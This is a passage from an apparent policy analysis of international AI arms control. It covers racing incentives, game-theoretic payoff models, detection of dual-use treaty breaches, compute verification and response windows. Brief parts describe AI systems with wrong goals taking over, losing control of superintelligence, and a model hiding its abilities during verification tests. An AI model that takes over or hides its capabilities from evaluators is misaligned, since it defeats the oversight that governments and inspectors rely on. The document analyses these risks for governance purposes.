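The government making the claim also has an interest in exaggerating the danger, since a good excuse may reduce the punishment for a breach. It may withhold its evidence for an honest reason, such as protecting a spy, but outsiders can't easily tell this from exaggeration. Or it may sincerely believe something that others find absurd. In 1941, Japan could have given up its domination of China and remained independent, but Jervis writes that by its leaders' values this would have amounted to sacrificing national survival.

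Claims about a rival's AI are especially hard to check because they concern systems that may not exist yet. In her contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. During that period states know little about how far their rivals have got, so an alarmed government and its critics may both lack proof of whether the danger is real.

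### The case that waiting would be fatal

A cap on the most advanced AI could threaten a state's survival in peacetime if one of the forbidden systems would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines such an advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely.

The argument starts from the claim that once AI systems can do most AI research, a small lead in time could become an enormous lead in capability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The leading country could use superhuman systems to design new weapons, find its rival's missile submarines and disable the networks that command the rival's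 nuclear forces.

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if enough of it would survive to strike back. A country that could prevent retaliation could disarm its rival or, more easily, threaten to do so unless the rival obeyed. The rival would then have no safe way to catch up. Even a well-meaning leader of the stronger country could offer the rival little reassurance, because governments can't bind their successors.

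*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If π is 0.5 and I is 1, raising D from 10 to 100 raises the required prize from 12 to 102, so more destructive weapons make it wiser to wait. In the paper's model of an AI race, the second mover has no comparable way to retaliate and ends up with almost nothing. Its restraint doesn't make a global catastrophe less likely either, because the other side carries on. Both sides therefore have reason to move first.

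The two dangers may also differ in timing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats domination by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, as a later one. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. That result follows from the formula, which leaves out the harm a catastrophe would cause, but an anxious defence ministry might well reason the same way.

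Under a treaty, this argument applies when a government suspects its rival of cheating. If it sees a one-in-ten chance that the rival is secretly close to a decisive system, it also sees a one-in-ten chance that the country will lose its independence by complying. Jervis recounts a similar dispute among American officials over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

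*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that foreign governments might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining such a lead. A government willing to take that risk would be very unlikely to let a treaty stop it from building its own system.

### The case that racing would be fatal

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main premises of this argument but reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, a country would have to get past three dangers to win the race.

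A state that broke an agreement in order to build superintelligence would first have to avoid a war. If superintelligence could cancel out nuclear deterrence, rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. They might hope to limit the attack, perhaps by using cyber or conventional weapons. Keeping the project secret would be very hard. If rivals could steal the model, the state would gain little lead, and if they couldn't, they would have more reason to attack. A rival might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

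*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which could tempt governments to let AI decide on nuclear launches.

The winner would then have to control what it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI can give one country a decisive advantage, losing control of it becomes both more likely and more serious. Only very rapid progress would put one country so far ahead, and it would leave little time to develop methods of control. The loss would be more serious because a system able to overpower the world's armies could also overpower its maker. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is in general.

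Even a superintelligence that stayed under human control could destroy the political system that produced it. The few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman present this as a threat to American democracy. It should also worry an authoritarian leadership, which would have to hand extraordinary power to some of its officials or engineers.

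If these dangers are real, each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same. This supports their claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain cooperation. But the low threshold depends on winning alone being worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint, an assumption that advocates of racing dispute.

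Another of their examples shows how a state could accept all these dangers and race anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, with results it considers equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. Katzke and Futerman answer that verified mutual restraint could lower the 20 per cent risk. The treaty therefore has to bring the risk of a rival's breakout below the risk that the government's own programme ends in disaster.

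### Doubts about the decisive lead

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also questions whether the winner would gain complete domination. AI may improve through many small steps, none of them decisive. A country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals could prevent a large gap by stealing the leader's models or, if they grew desperate, by sabotaging or attacking its data centres. An explosive acceleration in AI research might produce a large gap anyway, but it would also increase the chance that no government remained in control.

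James Fearon, whose models of arms control appeared in the previous section, argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or deliver warheads by other means. After a single failure, the attacker could lose several cities to retaliation.

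This is a strong objection to the decisive-lead argument, but a government might still breach an agreement. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do. If a government wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces, it has the same motive to defect as if the danger were real.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that advocates of racing underestimate its costs. They list five catastrophic risks:

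- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
- People misuse systems that do obey them.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from building AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions adds up to a collapse.
- People gradually hand control to machines.

Technical safety research mainly addresses the takeover risk. Reducing the other risks also requires laws, institutions and diplomacy, which are slow to develop. A race would weaken even the technical work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, and a test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a country that feels unable to stop.

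Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument in a series of payoff tables. The racers' version is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because a decisive lead is doubtful.

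Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is correct in the strict sense, because a government whose rival holds back now does equally well by racing or holding back. But racing is still better if the rival races, so the slightest doubt about the rival would lead a government to race. Restraint can be the better choice under uncertainty only if mutual restraint is worth more than winning alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that cooperation brings further benefits and that catastrophes such as human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, and either could make mutual restraint worth more.

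They also argue that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, whereas racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 2025 they did not think the world was yet in a race to AGI, partly because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems. But they count slowing down competitors among a racer's priorities, and the American chip restrictions of November 2026 at least resemble that. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, and a government convinced that the other side is cheating would see itself in that position.

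### How the risk of catastrophe changes the game

Gan's formulas from the previous section show how much risk it takes to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others.

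With the values used earlier, a country that is sure its rival will comply would rather comply too if p₁, the chance of catastrophe if only one country advances, is above 34 per cent. Above that level, the payoff from breaching alone, T = 5(1 − p₁) − 0.8, is less than C, the 2.5 that each country gets if both comply.

It will rarely be sure. At a risk of 38 per cent, T is 2.3, and a country that complies while its rival breaches gets S = 0.42. If both breach, each still gets R = 1.0. Let r be the probability that the rival complies. Complying is at least as good as breaching when

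2.5r + 0.42(1 − r) ≥ 2.3r + 1.0(1 − r),

or r ≥ 0.58/0.78 ≈ 0.74. The government has to think its rival at least 74 per cent likely to comply, far more than the 11 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's illustration. The difference arises because cheating an honest rival costs only 0.2 here, while trusting a dishonest one costs 0.58.

| Risk if one advances | Risk if both advance | T | R | S | When complying pays |
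|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | Never, in a single round |
| 35% | 40% | 2.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 | Rival at least 92% likely to comply |
| 38% | 40% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.42 | Rival at least 74% likely to comply |
| 50% | 50% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.30 | Rival at least 33% likely to comply |
| 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Rival at most 22% likely to comply |

The last row describes a different game, Chicken, which Jervis discusses. A race between both sides is now the worst outcome, but breaking out alone is still attractive. Each government wants to convince the other that it will advance regardless, so that the other has to give way. Warnings that an AI race would be disastrous could therefore encourage threats unless governments also believe that advancing alone is dangerous.

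A government that fears domination more needs a higher risk of catastrophe before it will comply. If the value of strategic control, Z, doubles to 8, the game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of about 43 per cent instead of 34. However high Z goes, this threshold stays below 55 per cent, because a catastrophe would also destroy the control the government hoped to win.

A leading country may be less willing to pause when its AI is more dangerous. In the model presented in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a leading country whose AI is slightly beyond the safe level pauses when its rival agrees to pace itself, but one far beyond that level keeps racing, at least for a time. This is presumably because safety would take so long to catch up that the benefits of a pause are too far in the future. If so, an agreement would be easier to reach before the leading country had gone far past what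 it could control.

### States that are already losing

The argument that racing defeats itself is weakest for a government that already expects defeat. Jervis notes that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. The others are also more likely to leave the hunt if they know he is starving. In the 38 per cent example, even a government whose own position was secure would stop complying once it thought its rival's desperation had pushed the chance that the rival would comply below 74 per cent.

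Suppose a country has a 60 per cent chance of being conquered if it complies, and a forbidden AI system would cut this to 20 per cent. The system also carries some risk of a global catastrophe, which the government considers as bad as conquest. Compliance gives the country a 40 per cent chance of survival. A breach gives it 80 per cent, multiplied by the chance of avoiding the catastrophe, so the government would accept a catastrophe risk of up to 50 per cent. A secure country that could cut its risk of conquest from 5 to 2 per cent would accept a catastrophe risk of only about 3 per cent. Neutral countries would share the risk of catastrophe without gaining any protection, and they might have no say in the decision.

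Few countries could train a frontier model from scratch while losing a war. The more likely danger is an existing system that the treaty forbids anyone to use, since a government could deploy it within days.

Many military uses of AI carry no comparable risk of a global catastrophe. Software that guides a drone to a tank may kill the wrong people, but it is very unlikely to threaten the survival of the country that uses it. If the catastrophe risk in Gan's formulas stays at 10 per cent whatever either side does, the payoff from breaching alone (T) rises to 3.7, from mutual breach (R) to 1.9 and from complying alone (S) to 0.7, while the payoff from mutual compliance (C) stays at 2.5. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma again. Mutual compliance is worth only 0.6 more than mutual breach, down from 1.5, because it saves money without making anyone safer from catastrophe. In the repeated game,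 the discount factor needed to sustain compliance rises from 0.32 to about 0.67.

Some military uses of AI create shared dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that swarms of autonomous weapons could threaten nuclear command systems, and that faster decisions leave less time to calm a crisis. The stag hunt could therefore apply to AI in nuclear command. Katzke and Futerman limit their proposal to superintelligence and suggest leaving military drones and automated cyberwarfare to separate agreements. A government that signed one of those agreements could not rely on its rival's fear of catastrophe to prevent cheating, so it would depend much more on detecting a breach and responding in time.

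## Why breaches involving dual-use technology are hard to detect

A state must detect a breach before it can respond. With dual-use technology, a cheating government can offer a lawful explanation for most of what its rival's satellites and spies might see. Some technologies offer much better cover than others, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) traces the difference to two properties.

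### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether its military and civilian versions share a production process, where states deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. A battleship carries armour and heavy guns that no cargo ship has, whereas many military drones look just like civilian ones.

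Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology. The deeper the integration, the more an inspector would learn by accident. An inspector at a nuclear power station finds out little about the country's army, but one at a commercial drone factory could learn how many military drones the country might build in a war, and where to bomb to prevent it. Inspections are more necessary when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but if the technology is also deeply integrated, they are more dangerous for the country being inspected.

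To test this idea, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since about 1760. They drew on existing lists of military innovations and checked their own list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They rated each technology high or low on both properties and split its history into separate cases where a rating changed, which gave them 29 cases. They then studied whether states reached agreements and what obstacles they faced.

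| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements, some without inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, including nuclear ones with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
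| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology | Almost none |

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. When the superpowers discussed a freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, so Washington stopped demanding inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

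Biological weapons programs are hard to detect because they need nothing as visible as a missile silo. The agents are microscopic, and the same equipment can grow them for vaccines or weapons. Companies in medicine, farming and food also use biotechnology, so thorough inspections would expose many commercial secrets.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the missile case by better spy satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe think the change in the rockets mattered more. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make AI easier to monitor by changing how they build and house it, without waiting for better sensors.

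The dataset is a weaker guide to AI than it seems. Only five cases fall into the worst group. One is the Biological Weapons Convention, which states did sign, but Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because nobody could verify it. They also exclude components and production equipment, so AI chips are not among the 24 technologies. An appendix rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and deeply integrated, but states have had little reason to limit most such technologies, so the lack of treaties on them is weak evidence for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe still expect the same two problems to defeat controls on military AI.

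### When proving compliance exposes a state to attack

Coe and Vaynman explain why a state might refuse inspections even if it has nothing to hide. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon in a given period, and τ the chance that the watcher detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the total that the two states gain from having an agreement, all of which the watcher could offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the programme's cost. Leaving out discounting, an agreement can hold if

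[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward that the cheat can expect to lose, either because the watcher detects the programme or because the finished weapon becomes visible. If S is 10, λ is 0.1 and k is 0.5, a 17 per cent chance of detection in each period is enough when G is 30, but the watcher needs a 50 per cent chance when G is 60. A weapon that might save the state has a high G, so the watcher needs a higher chance of detecting it.

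Coe and Vaynman also find that monitoring can undermine an agreement, because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. They also learn such things as where its defences are thin. Beyond a certain level of openness, the monitoring state would do better to exploit this knowledge by attacking or arming than to keep the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if that state can be confident of compliance at a lower level of openness. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

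When a government fears for its survival, the range of access that both it and those monitoring it would accept narrows. The government is more tempted to cheat, so the monitors demand more access. Leaks also become more dangerous to the government, so it can safely allow less access.

Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected him personally. The United States was meanwhile helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Almost all the obstruction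 happened at sites connected to his security, and senior American officials took it as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is a bold claim about a war with several possible motives, but the recordings are good evidence for the narrower point that a regime afraid of being overthrown can look guilty when it is complying.

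A state can also fear revealing that it is weak. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger that inspections will reveal military secrets. For the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time and proposed monitoring one missile factory with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

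### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention began as a British proposal. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972.

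When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, it was beginning to expand its biological weapons programme into the largest in history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not disprove it. They learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. When the American and British governments confronted Moscow the next year, it issued a denial that Biopreparat had helped write.

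Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same, according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by spreading false stories about a secret American programme. Without inspections, the United States had no convincing way to show that it had stopped making such weapons.

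The mistaken belief probably explains only part of the programme, which began in the 1920s. The government also had a large nuclear arsenal, so it had little reason to think its survival depended on anthrax. The case is therefore better evidence of how long a state can hide a breach than of why states break agreements when they fear for their survival.

### Training compute, finished models and battlefield software

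Forecasts about verifying "AI" tend to combine technologies that differ greatly in how visible they are. Training compute is the easiest to see, because a large data centre needs a lot of power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how these signs fade as a site shrinks. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

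One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. These results apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, partly because roughly a million of the world's 20 million leading AI chips may have no traceable owner.

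Whether this is good enough depends on the treaty's limit on training compute. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about three days. Even the shipping container would exceed it in under ten months. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which the 10,000-chip site would take about eight years to reach. A lower limit covers more of the dangerous systems but is much easier to exceed in secret.

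Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, so a breach at a declared site is much harder to detect than the site itself. Civilian and military uses are also closely integrated, since the same chips may run intelligence work that the government cannot let foreign inspectors see.

A finished model is even harder to monitor, because it is a file that people can copy and run on far fewer chips than it took to train. A copy helping an army plan attacks could be identical to one answering customers' questions. An inspector who examined the file closely enough to learn what it can do might also be able to steal it.

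Banned battlefield software is hard to tell apart from permitted software, and it is deeply integrated into military systems. An invaded state could change a setting on thousands of drones overnight, and satellites could not detect the change. To check, inspectors would need access to the drones' code, but that access could also show the enemy how to defeat the drones. No army is likely to allow this during a war.

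Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of possession for dual-use technologies like these, because outsiders can observe what a weapon does. But outsiders can then respond only after the damage is done, and the evidence may be ambiguous. A drone that hits a tank despite heavy jamming may have selected the target autonomously, but it may also have been controlled through a fibre-optic cable, or an officer may have selected the tank before launch.

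### Why better monitoring also reveals more secrets

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, places training compute between missile silos and biotechnology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, monitors might ask for each site's chip inventory, network traffic and records of use. They could also use this information to work out how fast the other country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

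AI tools that spot an undeclared training run could also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, and a rival could store those records until it had stronger tools. A government that expects this will release less data. The other side then becomes less certain that it is complying and asks for more access, which makes the first government more worried about spying. Daley argues that a technically better monitor can therefore make agreement less likely.

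Domestic politics can speed up this cycle, because no instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgements. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspection.

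Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means designing monitoring to reveal whether a site complied and as little else as possible. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. He also assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that believed waiting would be fatal would have little interest in warning its rival about a training run.

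### The case that nobody can verify limits on AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas countries compete in AI through chip-hours, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which inspectors could limit. The same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

Some opponents of negotiating an AI agreement with China expect it to cheat. In their view, American law would force American companies to comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. As evidence that export controls can be evaded, they cite Singapore's 2025 fraud charges against three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that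 found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They want the United States to deny China chips and chip-making equipment instead.

The Soviet biological programme supports part of this argument, since a closed state did exploit a treaty that a more open one obeyed. But Dodge and Hochberg overstate the legal contrast, because the United States has also escaped limits, by reinterpreting the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and later leaving it. The smuggling cases show that chips get past export controls when China has promised nothing and admits no inspectors. They don't show how well a treaty would work if it let inspectors count chips inside China.

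Dodge and Hochberg's other main precedent, German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles, is mostly a failure of enforcement. Allied inspectors struggled with some 7,000 factories, many able to make both civilian and military goods, and Rheinmetall managed to produce artillery under cover of railway work. But Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the inspections worked. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other governments knew of the German violations and lacked the will to act.

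Their preferred policy also relies on chips being traceable. They think allied controls could hold China back for as long as ten years if governments enforced them properly. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones. The same dependence on a few suppliers would help a treaty track new chips.

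### Which limits inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check some of what Dodge and Hochberg consider impossible to inspect. It assumes that the violator is a capable government willing to spend billions of dollars, and it treats tracking chips from the factory as more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

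| What inspectors would check | Method | Estimated time to develop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips stay where they should be | Count them in person | Under a year | Misses chips that nobody declared |
| Declared chips are not doing a large training run | Slow the connections between small groups of chips | Under a year | New training methods may need less communication |
| Records of a training run are true | Repeat parts of the run in a data centre that both sides trust | 1–5 years | Such a data centre does not yet exist |
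| The model tested is the model in use | Compare digital fingerprints made by secure chips | 1–4 years | The model may hide its abilities during the test |

Slowing the connections between groups of chips is one of the more promising near-term methods because inspectors would not have to read any code. Large training runs require thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data. A group of about 128 chips can answer users' questions without exchanging much data with other groups, so slow links between groups would block training but still let the chips answer questions. Measuring the chips' power use would be easier to fool, because a government could disguise training by running it perhaps 20 per cent more slowly.

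These methods are a reasonable answer to Dodge and Hochberg's argument for very large training runs at declared sites. They are much weaker against small hidden runs, and a cap on training can miss improvements that come from better algorithms or from giving a finished model more time to reason. To monitor how a state uses a finished model, inspectors would have to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart think the best hope is to keep the model inside a few closely guarded data centres, but this would help little once someone had taken a copy out. Their survey does not cover autonomous weapons.

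According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals still depend on advanced tools that are not ready for a treaty, such as cryptographic proof that a training run complied with the rules and chips that enforce limits themselves.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They also recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets. But a government that fears an attack may still expel the inspectors. Its rival would notice at once but would not know whether the government was about to break the agreement or was hiding its weaknesses from a possible attacker.

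## How much time a state has to answer a secret breach

The response window is the time between the start of a secret breach and the point at which the cheating state's gains become permanent and a response can no longer restore the injured state's position. Within that time, the injured state has to detect the breach, decide what to do, and respond early enough for its response to take effect.

### Detection that comes too late

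Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. He returned to the subject in a 1961 article, which Roberts (2001) discusses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé thought a cheat risks very little if the injured state merely restores the military balance that would have existed without the treaty. The cheat gets ahead if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does, or as he put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". A harsher response would deter more, but the injured state would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

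American officials later judged a treaty partly by whether they would have time to respond to a violation. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, defended the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles in a speech reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles, but argued that it could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without American intelligence noticing. The United States would therefore have time to respond before the missiles mattered militarily.

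*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets much the same standard, that a breach should be detected before a country gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. AI may give less warning than missiles did, because a state could start using a secretly trained model on the day its training ended.

The missile treaty also shows how slowly governments can respond to a breach they have already noticed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American intelligence believed that by the mid-2000s Russia had secretly begun developing a banned cruise missile. Russia tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then at short range from a mobile launcher. It took both sets of tests together to show that the missile was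 banned.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The United States notices activity that raises concerns |
| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | Washington publicly declares a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| December 2017 | Washington announces economic measures and research on a missile of its own |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends |

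The United States took 41 months to go from publicly finding that Russia had committed a violation to researching a matching weapon. It could tolerate the delay because James Mattis, about to become defence secretary, judged in early 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage. The episode shows that years can pass between a suspicion and a response when the accused state denies everything, even with a dedicated commission for settling disputes, but not how fast a government would move if it thought its survival was at stake.

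### How much monitoring would deter a breach

Gan's model of an AI pause, whose payoffs appeared earlier, estimates how long a state has to respond to a secret breach. The pause lasts 36 months, and the follower starts it six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its initial lag. At first it gets about 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, but there is less to absorb as the gap closes, and its own research is slow. Gan treats the leader's time to respond as this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme.

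Monitoring produces m findings a month on average, arriving at random. The chance that the other side discovers a breach within a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that the other side discovers in time ends up in a race worth R, and one that escapes gets T. A country therefore does at least as well by complying, which is worth C, when

e^(−mw)(T − R) ≤ C − R, or m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w.

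With Gan's values (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0), the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Dividing it by a 12-month window gives 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 31 months and the chance of catching a breach in time is 32 per cent. That chance is enough to deter cheating because a state that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time.

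If the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time, which might alarm a government that cared about its own safety and not just its rival's incentives. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate that gives 68 per cent.

Monitoring also has to be worth paying for. Each country pays η for every unit of m, and it will join only if the agreement, after that cost, is at least as good as a race. This gives an upper limit:

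m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. The deterrent level of 0.032 is below this limit, but the 0.19 needed to stop nine breaches in ten is far above it. An agreement is supportable when some level of monitoring is high enough to deter a breach and low enough for both countries to accept. It can still fail, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

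Iklé's harsher response would make the first condition easier to meet. If other countries could impose an extra penalty of 1.0 on a cheating state they caught in time, the logarithm would fall to ln(3.2/2.5), and a 22 per cent chance of detection would be enough. Those countries would have to be willing to bear their own share of the burden, which Iklé doubted.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

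Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later in the pause has more computing power for its secret programme, even though the leader's visible capability lead has not changed. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months by month 24.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of complying after monitoring costs | Supportable? |
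|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so both would rather race at month 24 than pay for enough monitoring. The two conditions meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. Gan calls this the agreement's clock.

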